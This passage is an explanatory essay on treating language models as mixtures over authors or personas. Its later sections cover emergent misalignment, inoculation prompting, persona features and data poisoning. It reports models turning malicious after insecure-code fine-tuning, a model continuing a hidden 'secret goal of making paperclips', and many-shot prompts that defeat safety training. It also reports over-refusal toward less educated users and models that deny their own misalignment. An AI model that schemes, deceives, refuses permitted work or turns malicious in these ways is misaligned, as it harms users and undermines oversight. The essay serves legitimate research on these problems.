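In an exact mixture sampled at temperature 1, the villain's average weight stays constant. Suppose the villain starts with a weight of 0.1 and has a 10% chance of an outburst in each reply, while the good character never has one. After 20 replies, the villain has revealed itself in 8.8% of conversations. In the rest, its weight has fallen to 0.013, because each polite reply is slightly more likely from the good character. The average weight is still 0.1, so the villain will reveal itself in at most 10% of conversations, however long they last. A villain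 who pretended perfectly would keep its weight of 0.1 but never have an outburst. Nardo is right that the evidence is lopsided, since one outburst identifies the villain while polite replies favour the good character only gradually, but this affects how suddenly the weights change, not their average.

The claim therefore needs a further assumption. One possibility is that good characters in the training data often turn bad and rarely turn back. The weight of each kind of story would stay the same on average, but the character could change within the story. If a character had a 1% chance of turning in each reply and never recovered, it would have turned by the 100th reply in 63% of conversations.

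Limited memory could also produce a drift. If the earliest replies no longer fit in the text the model reads, evidence of good behaviour stops accumulating, and the chance of an outburst no longer falls towards zero. But an outburst would eventually drop out of that text too, so the villain would have to keep revealing itself for the drift to last.

A hostile user can also make the model settle on the villain by supplying enough evidence for it. The martingale property doesn't rule this out, because it covers only text sampled from the model's own predictions.

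Real models are not exact mixtures, and Falck et al. and Kim et al. both found that models' predictions can drift. Neither group studied characters, so their results do not show that drift tends toward bad ones.

Nardo's evidence for the collapse comes from conversations with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, in which it became rude or rebellious and did not become friendly again. The examples come from a list of the chatbot's bad behavior, so they cannot show how often it misbehaved or recovered. The chatbot had also gone through post-training, and its users' messages were part of each conversation. The examples also fit a simpler explanation, that one rude message in an argument usually leads to more.

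A proper test would give a base model a prompt that establishes a polite character. Researchers would sample many long dialogues at temperature 1, with the model writing both sides, and count how often the character turns bad and how often a bad character turns good. If the collapse is real, the share of bad characters should keep rising with the length of the dialogue, well above the probability that the model assigned to a bad character at the start.

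## Why the same instruction gets different answers from different apparent sources

In Nardo's pink elephants example, a forum's rule was evidence about the forum. Similarly, to a model trained only to predict text, every instruction in a prompt is part of a document and evidence about what kind of document it is. In a chat log, a story usually follows a request for one, but in a list of writing exercises, the next item is another request.

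### Requests that a base model continues

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) compares GPT-3, a base model, with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI post-trained to follow instructions. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story. The researchers also showed both models a short program and asked about the purpose of a list in the code. GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options, and InstructGPT explained the list, though not quite correctly. The researchers picked these prompts to illustrate the difference, but they did not pick among the outputs.

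GPT-3 answered the question about the program roughly half the time. The question could appear in an exam paper or on a programming forum, so this result would be expected if the model continued a different kind of document in different runs. Another prompt was a question about why it is important to eat socks after meditating. GPT-3 continued with a mock-spiritual dialogue about enlightenment and smelly feet, which is a reasonable prediction because such a question is far more likely to appear in a spoof than in serious writing. InstructGPT responded as if the premise were true and listed theories that experts supposedly hold.

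### A boast that backfires

If an instruction is evidence of who wrote a document, asking for quality can make a good answer less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that experts write 20% of the documents in which a certain question might appear, promoters write 5%, and we ignore all other sources. A prompt opens with "flawless answer by the world's greatest expert". Real experts hardly ever describe their work this way, but promoters sometimes do, so the phrase can make a promoter the more likely source even though experts write more of the documents.

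| | Experts | Promoters |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Share of the two before the boast | 80% | 20% |
| Probability of the boast | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Prior × probability | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |
| Share of the two after the boast | 4% | 96% |

If experts are right 90% of the time and promoters 30%, the boastful phrase lowers the expected accuracy from 78% to 32%. To make an expert and a promoter equally likely, the prompt would need a detail that experts include 25 times as often as promoters do, such as a careful statement of when the answer does not apply. The effect depends on who uses the phrase in the training data. If many prompts there had such boasts followed by good answers, the same phrase would raise the expected accuracy.

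Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, studied prompts in a setting simple enough to find the best one by trying them all. In one experiment, the training sequences came from two equally common coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 70%. The best prompt for making an ideal predictor produce 70% heads is all heads, because it is stronger evidence for the 70% coin than a prompt with 70% heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of that coin by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, while each tail multiplies them by 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. Seven heads and three tails therefore give odds of about 340 to 1, and ten heads give about 276,000 to 1.

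The best prompt is the one that most clearly separates the wanted source from the others, and it need not look like the wanted output. With coin flips, a prompt of all heads would be a bad choice if the training coins were equally likely to have any bias, because a predictor would then give heads a 92% probability. Someone who doesn't know the training data can't tell which prompt is better. When Wenliang and colleagues scored prompts on a limited sample of the wanted output, even an exhaustive search did not reliably find the best one, partly because many were almost equally good. They also found that demonstrations by an expert were less effective than the best prompt in a simple gambling task. Their experiments used binary sequences, which they describe as a drastic simplification of natural language.

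### Code that follows buggy code

Researchers can test the idea on real models by keeping the request the same and changing who seems to be making it. An early test used Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained further on public code. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Codex wrote buggier code when the prompt contained subtly buggy code than when it contained good code, even though the prompt told it to write correct code. Its results after good code showed that it could write code with fewer bugs.

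The researchers thought the bugs were unlikely to have confused the model much, because such mistakes are common in public code and would have been familiar. The bugs, such as counting one step too far, let a program run but give a wrong answer. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) adds that the gap between prompts with and without bugs grew with model size, even as larger models wrote more correct code overall. Its explanation is that buggy code tends to precede more buggy code in the training data, so a better predictor will imitate it more closely. Confusion would be more likely to shrink as models improved.

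A later experiment found a much larger effect, but it is weaker evidence for the theory. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), four models had to finish programs whose opening lines contained a potential bug. On one set of problems, the share of programs that worked fell from 41–55% to 0.5–3%. But the models had to work around the bug, so an ending that would have been right after clean code could now be wrong. If the models had inferred a careless programmer, their predictions would have changed, but their most common endings often stayed the same, which suggests that they had overlooked the bug.

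### Users who seem less educated

Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that models answered questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, less accurately after a short biography of a "very uneducated" user than after one of a "very educated" user. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, point out that this study used models that were not public and did not report their accuracy without a biography.

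Poole-Dayan and colleagues filled both gaps and added SciQ, a set of 1,000 school science questions. In one experiment, the biographies for each country had very similar wording and the same hobbies but differed in the person's education.

| Correct on SciQ (%) | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
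| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Only Claude showed the pattern the theory predicts. GPT-4's performance hardly changed. Llama did much worse with any biography, and worse for the educated American than for the uneducated one, so the extra text itself may have lowered its performance.

Claude's replies suggest two causes. Some read like a continuation of the user's writing. When a user who wrote in broken English asked about ancient statues, Claude correctly answered that they had been painted, but began "I tink Greek and Roman statue were painted in vibrant color". Other replies treated the user as someone to protect. Claude refused to tell a less educated Russian user which bombs release a much larger share of their energy as heat than conventional bombs do, and offered to talk about fishing instead. It refused about 11% of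 questions from less educated foreign users and 3.6% of questions asked without a biography. Refusals counted as wrong answers, so they probably explain part of the fall in accuracy. Both Poole-Dayan and colleagues and Perez and colleagues also suspect post-training, because the people who rate answers may reward a model for confirming what they already believe.

A replication on other questions found almost no difference between the biographies. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) put similar biographies before 750 hand-checked reasoning problems. Averaged over six models, including Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, both biographies lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and the difference between them was 0.1 points. The choice of questions might explain some of the disagreement. An uneducated writer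 is plausibly more likely to repeat a popular misconception, so the apparent source may matter more on TruthfulQA than on a logic puzzle. But that can't explain Claude's results on school science.

### Tests on newer models

Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, tested whether a one-sentence self-description from the user affects how accurately models answer factual questions. They compared three conditions: no description, a description of a person likely to ask that question, and a description of a person chosen at random, such as an aspiring shipbroker. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, the random description significantly lowered the accuracy of all six models they tested.

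| Correct on PubMedQA (%) | No description | Likely asker | Random person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 40 | 48 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 55 | 44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49 | 51 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45 | 48 | 42 |

This looks like inference about the source, since a medical question is more likely to appear in a document by a medical researcher. The newer models also varied less, and hardly at all on easy trivia.

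Two other results are harder to reconcile with the theory. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 31.5% of the time without a description of the user. Its accuracy fell to 14.5% when the user seemed credulous, but also to 16% when the user was a sceptic, such as a historian who insists on primary sources, even though a text by such a historian should be more reliable than average. The second result comes from 2,000 questions that models got right either with no description or with a random one, but not both. In 868 cases the model answered that it didn't know, and in 206 it refused because the question seemed irrelevant to the user. Only 35 answers were written as if the model were the person described. One of these, a reply to an orthodontist's question about a river, stated that the model's own knowledge was of dentistry. These models were therefore mostly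 adjusting to an audience, often badly, rather than continuing the user's text.

The largest recent test, *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026), varied how fluently the user wrote. The researchers collected real requests for writing help in English and Chinese, had a model translate Chinese ones into English at controlled levels of skill, and sent 5,000 of these versions to 34 open models. Prompts with thinner content, looser organisation or a poorer vocabulary got replies with the same weaknesses. The models did not copy misspellings or grammatical errors, though one might expect a base model to do so when continuing the user's document.

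The replies were also less useful. Each extra point for an aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, went with a reply rated 0.04 to 0.14 points higher for quality, on a five-point scale. A model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher. It isn't clear how much of this is due to the model inferring a less able writer. A vague request gives any reader less information, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that clarity may explain why content and mechanics mattered most. When they compared pairs of requests with similar meanings, better organisation made almost no difference and better grammar went with slightly worse replies. A language model rated the replies, and its scores correlated only moderately (0.55) with those of two people.

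### Expert personas

There is only poor evidence that telling a model it is an expert improves its answers, as we would expect if the apparent source determined their quality. Vaugrante and colleagues found an average gain of about one percentage point on their reasoning problems, which was not statistically significant. Zheng and colleagues tested persona labels in 2024 and found small, hard-to-predict effects on multiple-choice accuracy, according to *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026). *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) describes the wider literature as mixed, since some studies have found that roles improve reasoning or specialist knowledge.

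The theory can accommodate these results in several ways. Anyone can write "you are an expert", so the phrase is weak evidence that an expert is writing. A persona also can't supply a fact that the model never learned. And a chatbot may already answer much as an expert would. Suppose an expert source is right 90% of the time, an ordinary one is right 40% of the time, and the model gives the expert source a weight of 0.95. Raising that weight to 0.99 would improve accuracy by only two points.

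These explanations predict that an expert persona will help most with a base model, and on questions where many writers share a false belief. The "Professor Smith" prompt made answers on TruthfulQA more truthful, which fits the second prediction, although it may have worked partly as an instruction.

An expert's answer differs from a layperson's in more than accuracy, so accuracy may be the wrong thing to measure. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* compares answers to real users' requests with and without the persona the user assigned. It looks for greater depth and more complete procedures, but also for unsupported specific claims and departures from the instructions. A model that imitates an expert could easily show all four, since experts cite particular cases and a model can invent them.

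### How much the instruction matters

An instruction is evidence about the source, but it also determines what a given source would write next. The prompt x appears in both factors of the mixture formula, p(s | x) and p(y | x, s), so the formula does not imply the strong version of the theory, in which instructions work solely by changing the source. An assistant that follows orders will write about frogs for one request and about socks for another without becoming a different assistant.

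Experiments on post-trained models also count against the strong version. InstructGPT's text was about as toxic as GPT-3's without special instructions, less toxic when Ouyang and colleagues asked for respectful text, and much more toxic when they asked for toxic text. InstructGPT also followed instructions in other languages, although its fine-tuning examples were almost entirely in English. It often replied in English to a prompt in another language, which is a natural mistake for an assistant trained mostly in English but a very unlikely way for a document in that other language to continue.

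Akpinar and colleagues found that an instruction can cancel much of the effect of who the user appears to be. A random self-description changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on SimpleQA by 22% relative to its accuracy with no description. Adding an instruction to be an objective question-answering assistant reduced the change to 0.3%. For the older Claude 3 Sonnet, the instruction reduced the change only from 89% to 58%.

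One can still describe all this as a source, an assistant that obeys instructions regardless of who is asking. Post-training gives that source most of the probability before the model reads the request, so the request's style affects the answer less. The apparent source should matter most in base models, and in chatbots when the instruction doesn't specify how well or in what manner to answer. The Codex and fluency results and the small effects of personas on factual accuracy fit this pattern.

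### Advice for writing prompts

*Conditioning Predictive Models* examines how to prompt a system that only predicts so that it produces good research. It starts from the premise that a prompt can only supply observations. A user can show the model a page that claims to contain a solution, but can't make that claim true. The model will predict whatever most probably lies behind such a page. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, an earlier essay written under Hubinger's guidance, makes the same point with a request for a lot of paperclips. The most likely continuation is that someone buys them at a shop, because the model ranks outcomes by probability and not by how well they meet the request.

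Hubinger and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-3.5. Given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that there was no single solution and that the problem needed a comprehensive approach. This is a fair prediction of what an article with that title would contain. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the heading (ARC is a research organisation), the model wrote the introduction to a report that promised a full solution. They acknowledge that the model may only have been predicting a report that claims more. They took only one sample per prompt, and the model had already gone through post-training.

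Their main advice is to add evidence that the wrong sources would find hard to fake. A textbook that solves a famous problem might be an April Fools' joke, so the prompt could show that it was online on several days other than 1 April, that specialists had analysed it in detail, and that known researchers had endorsed it with cryptographic signatures. Each of these is unlikely if the textbook is a joke, so each shifts a lot of weight to the real textbook in the log-odds formula. Genuine dates and web addresses in the training data would help in the same way, as long as developers never mislabel them.

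Future dates are less useful because a model asked for an article from 2050 may predict a present-day article that pretends to come from 2050. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" to mean the present even when the text was supposed to be from a later date. A related model often judged news excerpts inauthentic if they were dated after 2022, though it could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. Hubinger and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

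Each impressive detail added as evidence also makes the whole scene less likely to have occurred, and at some point the best explanation is that somebody made it up as a prompt. A model that reached this conclusion might extend the prompt instead of writing the research.

Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned that an AI may be the most likely author of very capable text. An exceptionally strong game of chess was probably played by two great human players in 1990, but by 2022 such a game was almost certainly played by computers. They had another GPT-3.5 model write an article about the future of AI and then complete its byline, and the model wrote "an AI writer". When they asked for the byline before the article, it wrote the name Sophia. The model may have inferred an AI author from the article's bland style, but post-training could also have made it more likely to call itself an AI.

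If that imagined AI has harmful aims, the model may predict text written to manipulate readers. Suppose the model assigns a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 to the author being a hostile AI that could fake any document. If the probability that people would produce the document described in the prompt is 1 in 10, the odds are about 100 to 1 against the AI being the author. If that probability is 1 in 100,000, the odds are about 100 to 1 in favour. Requests for more extraordinary work therefore shift the prediction towards what a hostile AI would write.

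Proposed remedies include describing a world in which AI progress has stalled, or training only on text from before capable AI existed. None of them rules out the possibility that a hostile AI already exists and has faked the evidence. The simplest proposal is to request less impressive work. One could write a series of prompts that describe steadily more impressive work, measure the quality of the results, and stop when it no longer improves, because going further would add risk without improving the answers.

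This advice assumes a model that works mainly as a predictor. The authors think that may still be a good description after post-training, but they are unsure, and the experiments on instructions give some reason to doubt it. Their worry about AI authorship applies whenever a model treats an AI as the more probable author, even if the model is poor at recognising AI text.

### Choosing a prompt by its effect on the posterior

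People usually improve prompts by trial and error. In July 2026, Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, described a way to choose one by calculating how it would change the weights of the sources. They want to find prompts that bring out bad behaviour which ordinary testing would miss. If U is a score for each continuation and μ(s) is the average score of continuations by source s, the expected score after prompt z is

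J(z) = Σₛ μ(s) · p(s | z)

(This is the form for sources whose next symbol doesn't depend on earlier ones. Otherwise, μ also depends on how the prompt ends.) A good prompt gives high weight to sources with high scores. The method, called Posterior Prefix Tuning, finds one in four steps:

1. The model generates 5,000 long sequences without a prompt. The frequencies of the symbols in each sequence reveal one source, so together the sequences are a sample from the model's prior.
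2. The researchers calculate or estimate how well each sampled source scores.
3. They start with a random recipe for writing prompts and adjust it repeatedly. Each adjustment favours symbols that raise the weight of high-scoring sources relative to low-scoring ones.
4. They turn the finished recipe into an actual prompt.

The search runs the model only in the first step, and the same 5,000 sequences can be reused for any number of goals.

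Baker and colleagues tested the method on two small transformers trained on sequences of zeros and ones, with prompts of 6 or 50 symbols and continuations of four. In the first transformer's data, each symbol was an independent coin flip, while in the second's it depended on the symbol before. They compared the method with a standard search that repeatedly runs the model and changes one symbol at a time. When the goal was to imitate a chosen pattern of transitions, the method usually did clearly better than the standard search on the second transformer. When the goal was to write correctly nested brackets, the best version of the method found the optimal 6-symbol prompt every time. With 50-symbol prompts, only about 2% of its continuations succeeded, compared with 61% for the standard search.

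The method works only on a model whose predictions are a weighted average over sources, and whose sources are simple enough to read from its output. The two small transformers had both properties because the researchers generated their training data that way. Baker and colleagues expect real language models to fit the formula "at best loosely". An author or a genre also can't be summarised by counting symbols, so nobody can yet use the method to choose a prompt written in ordinary language.

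## How post-training narrows the sources to an assistant

Post-training makes a helpful writer the most probable source of a chatbot's replies, so the user's prompt does not have to. But other sources remain possible. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued with the closing lines of a programming notebook's data file instead of a poem, much as a base model might. Post-training seems to narrow the range of sources mainly in documents that are dialogues between a user and an assistant.

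### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues' persona selection model, which they published in February 2026, is a theory of this narrowing. It starts from the idea that pretraining gives a network a distribution over personas. That distribution includes many guesses about what the Assistant in a dialogue is like, such as helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example, in which the Assistant gives reply y to input x, is then evidence about the Assistant:

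p(persona | x, y) ∝ p(persona) · p(y | x, persona)

Post-training also follows Bayes' rule, except that the evidence changes the network's weights instead of being in the prompt. Training on a reply should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that input. The result is still a distribution over characters, so a prompt can shift it further. Marks and colleagues use this to explain why a prompt full of examples in which the Assistant obeys harmful requests can defeat safety training. The examples are overwhelming evidence for an Assistant that obeys all such requests.

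The theory allows post-training to teach new skills, such as the syntax for operating Anthropic's software tools, which no character in the pretraining data knew. It also allows the Assistant to be a different character in different contexts, and the model to break character or portray the Assistant poorly. It leaves open whether the Assistant accounts for everything a chatbot does. These allowances are reasonable, but they make the theory hard to refute, because a strange reply can be explained as a different character, a break in character or a poor portrayal.

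Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to say that fine-tuning is only conditioning, which would mean that a chatbot predicts text as its base model would after observing the training examples. In one of their tests, the Assistant's preferences affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a probability puzzle and a plan to poison a city's water. The model produced the result that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across many variants of this test, the base model typically produced each result about half the time.

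### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence for the theory comes from a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests in which the assistant supplied insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

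To see how the persona selection model explains it, suppose that the Assistant could be one of three characters. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Careful and honest | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before fine-tuning | 98.9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of insecure code after an ordinary request | 0.5% | 20% | 50% |
| Weight after one such example | 66% | 27% | 7% |
| Weight after three | 0.06% | 39% | 61% |
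| Chance of insecure code when the user asks for it | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Weight after any number of these examples | 98.9% | 1% | 0.1% |

A malicious character would also give malicious answers about medicine or politics, so the bad behaviour spreads beyond code.

The table gives carelessness a prior ten times as high as malice, which allows for the possibility that careless programmers write far more insecure code than saboteurs do. Malice becomes the more likely explanation only because a saboteur would write insecure code more consistently. If both wrote insecure code half the time, the weights would be about 91% careless and 9% malicious. Malice would still be much more likely than before, so the direction of the prediction is fairly safe, but its size depends on probabilities that nobody has measured. Marks and colleagues were also explaining a result they already knew.

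Taken literally, the calculation also predicts too large a change. After thousands of examples, it would put the probability of an honest Assistant near zero, yet fine-tuned models misbehave in only some runs. The examples are so similar that they should count for much less than thousands of independent observations, and gradient descent doesn't necessarily weight them the way Bayes' rule does.

Marks and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained to use archaic bird names. The model then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, saying, for instance, that the United States has 38 states. Few living people use those bird names, so the training examples are good evidence of when the writer lived.

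In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of spread after training GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. The model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when they asked it for quick ways to make money. Reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a score for each answer it writes, had a similar effect when wrong answers scored higher. A score contains very little information, so the rest of the malicious behaviour probably came from something the network had already learned.

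### Inoculation prompting

The last two rows of the table show why training on the same code can be harmless. An honest assistant may also supply insecure code if a user asks for it, so the reply is no longer evidence of malice. Betley and colleagues included such a dataset, in which users wanted the code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching, and found no broad misalignment after training on it.

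In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example and removed it for testing. This almost eliminated emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code and on two other datasets, although the models trained on insecure code still wrote it. A prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code also worked, but a very similar prompt that didn't mention them failed.

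One of their experiments supports the idea that such prompts work through what the model has learned about a character. They taught a small Qwen model that Alice answers in German and Bob in Spanish, then trained it on more German answers. Bob started answering in German too if the prompt for these answers described a helpful assistant, but kept to Spanish if it was "You are Alice". Without the first stage of training, the Alice prompt didn't stop Bob from switching to German.

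Tan and colleagues prefer a simpler explanation, that the prompt makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising and so leaves training less to change. Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) supports this with its finding that a prompt protects better if it brings out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training. The two explanations overlap, since a reply that every plausible character would give is both unsurprising and uninformative about character. But some of Tan and colleagues' results are hard to explain through character. Training on lists of numbers written by an owl-loving model raised the share of answers naming the owl as a favourite animal from about 10% to 25%. A prompt about hating owls prevented this, but one about loving birds did not.

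Inoculation may also hide misalignment rather than prevent it. Dubiński and colleagues tested fine-tuned models on ordinary questions and on prompts that resembled the training data. The table shows the share of GPT-4.1's answers that were misaligned.

| Training data | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | near 0 | near 0 | Material for a class |
| Insecure code that users asked for | near 0 | 7.1% | Material for a class |
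| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | at most 2.1% | 31.2% | Answer as a Python string |
| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful chat | at most 2.1% | 43.3% | Answer as a Python string |

The second row is a problem for the simple account. If a request for insecure code removed all evidence of malice, the classroom prompt should not have brought out misaligned answers. But the effect does not appear in every model. GPT-4o gave only 0.3% misaligned answers in the same test.

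Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless answers that match Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The trained model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when the question used the same answer format as the 90 examples. Inoculation, which here meant adding "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts, reduced this rate to 1% or less in seven of ten training runs. But using the same sentence at test time raised the rate to nearly 100%, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often led the model to call itself Hitler. The persona selection model allows the Assistant's character to depend on the prompt, but it doesn't clearly explain why an instruction would be evidence for the character it rules out. GPT-4.1 probably learned to associate the persona with the instruction's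 wording as well as its meaning.

### Personas in the activations

If fine-tuning selects a persona that the base model already had, that persona should be visible in the activations. Wang and colleagues looked for it with a sparse autoencoder trained on some of GPT-4o's pretraining data. Of its 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after harmful fine-tuning and steered the model with each. They call the most effective one the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary documents, it responds most strongly to speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil villain. Subtracting it from misaligned models reduced their misalignment, so those models were relying on something the feature captures.

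The feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the comparison. It also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, before any misaligned answers appeared. Several other features in the top ten respond to sarcasm. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate a feature for sarcasm in fiction, and subtly wrong advice tended to activate one for understatement, as if the network had inferred that the source might be either malicious or joking.

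Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for deception and sarcasm and weakened those for the assistant's identity. Steering a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also asked whether ordinary human writing could cause emergent misalignment, and concluded that a relevant subject is not enough. The structure of the replies or their machine-written phrasing also matters, which a theory based only on the writer's character would not predict.

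Persona vectors are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as evil, flattery or a tendency to make things up. According to Marks and colleagues, Runjin Chen and others showed in 2025 that training data, instructions and examples in the prompt can all move a model along the same vectors. This is some of the best evidence that fine-tuning resembles conditioning, because both act on the same internal quantity. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors from early in pretraining still steer the finished chatbot. Post-training evidently keeps these directions and changes how strongly the model expresses them.

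In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues describe a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to the Assistant. Steering a model towards the Assistant end reinforces helpful and harmless behaviour, and steering it away makes it more likely to identify as something else. Marks and colleagues report that the same axis exists in the base models, where it seems to represent human characters who resemble the Assistant, and that helpful professionals lie close to the Assistant. Some conversations, such as emotional ones, move the model away from the Assistant end, and how far it moves predicts harmful or bizarre behaviour. The martingale property does not rule out this drift, because the user writes part of the conversation.

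### Stories about AI in the training data

A chatbot learns early in post-training that the Assistant is an AI, so descriptions of AIs in the pretraining data could shape its character. Marks and colleagues started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a thought about not revealing its "secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". Nothing in its post-training would plausibly have rewarded that goal, but it is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI.

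Tice and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by changing the pretraining data. Marks and colleagues report that adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs made the resulting assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better. In Bayesian terms, the extra documents changed the prior, and post-training did not erase the difference.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) suggests that such a prior may have little effect on behaviour by itself. A model trained on documents about the desired persona from the start of pretraining scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the gap appeared only after post-training that tied the Assistant to that persona. The base model may not have connected the multiple-choice questions with the character in the documents.

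### Where the theory may fail

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant explains, and they describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the network has alien goals and uses the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it resembles an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals. In between, post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches between personas. Suppose developers train a chatbot to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to answer those questions as a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. The chatbot would then be deceiving its users even though the character was telling the truth.

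Long reinforcement learning might also produce goals that belong to no persona. Networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone, without any human text. Marks and colleagues expect post-training to reuse personas as long as that is the easiest way to get a high score. Their impression, which is not based on measurement, is that the theory remained at least as good a guide during 2025, when developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning, but they accept that this may not last.

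Some answers do not sound like any character. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, the model reasoned that the sum was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. They suggest that the network was trying to portray an Assistant who is knowledgeable but tends to say no to such questions. A simple bias towards "no" explains the answer just as well without assuming a character.

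Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested whether harmful fine-tuning produces a coherent character. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six datasets and asked each model whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI. They also measured how often at least one of ten answers to a question was harmful.

| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries | Chose the misaligned description |
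|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical and extreme-sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |

When the model trained on insecure code had to pick its own answer from a pair, it chose correctly for 97% of its harmless answers but only 14% of its very harmful ones. Weckauff and colleagues conclude that harmful fine-tuning does not produce a single malicious persona. These models might still have adopted a deceptive character, since a saboteur would also deny being one. But the persona selection model gave no reason to expect that a model trained on legal advice would be deceptive and one trained on medical advice would be candid. In a preliminary analysis of the activations, the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-description were nearly perpendicular, which suggests that training can change one without the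 other.

Other explanations don't involve a persona. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses one by Wyse and colleagues, in which fine-tuning makes a model follow instructions more readily and infer hostile intent from its prompts.

Training may also distort the Assistant instead of selecting among characters the base model had already learned. Under heavy reinforcement learning, for example, an honest Assistant might stay honest in name while its concept of honesty expands to include convenient falsehoods. The result could be a character unlike any in the pretraining data. Wang and colleagues' attempts to reverse misalignment favour selection, since 120 examples of secure code were enough to cut misaligned answers to 0.1%. But Dubiński and colleagues found that even after training on 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o still misbehaved about 0.4%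 of the time when the prompt resembled the insecure-code data.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) has more direct evidence of distortion. After harmful fine-tuning, models that filled in questionnaires as various characters chose extreme ratings more often and answered less consistently when given the same question again in the same role. In Qwen3-235B, the activations for different characters also varied along fewer dimensions. This suggests that fine-tuning did more than make a malicious Assistant more probable, since that change alone should have left the model just as good at portraying other characters.

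Even ordinary post-training does more than give extra weight to the Assistant character. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) compared how strongly personas affect models' answers at different stages of training, and found that training could make a model respond more to personas overall but less to a particular attribute. If training only shifted weight towards the Assistant, we would expect all persona effects to weaken together.
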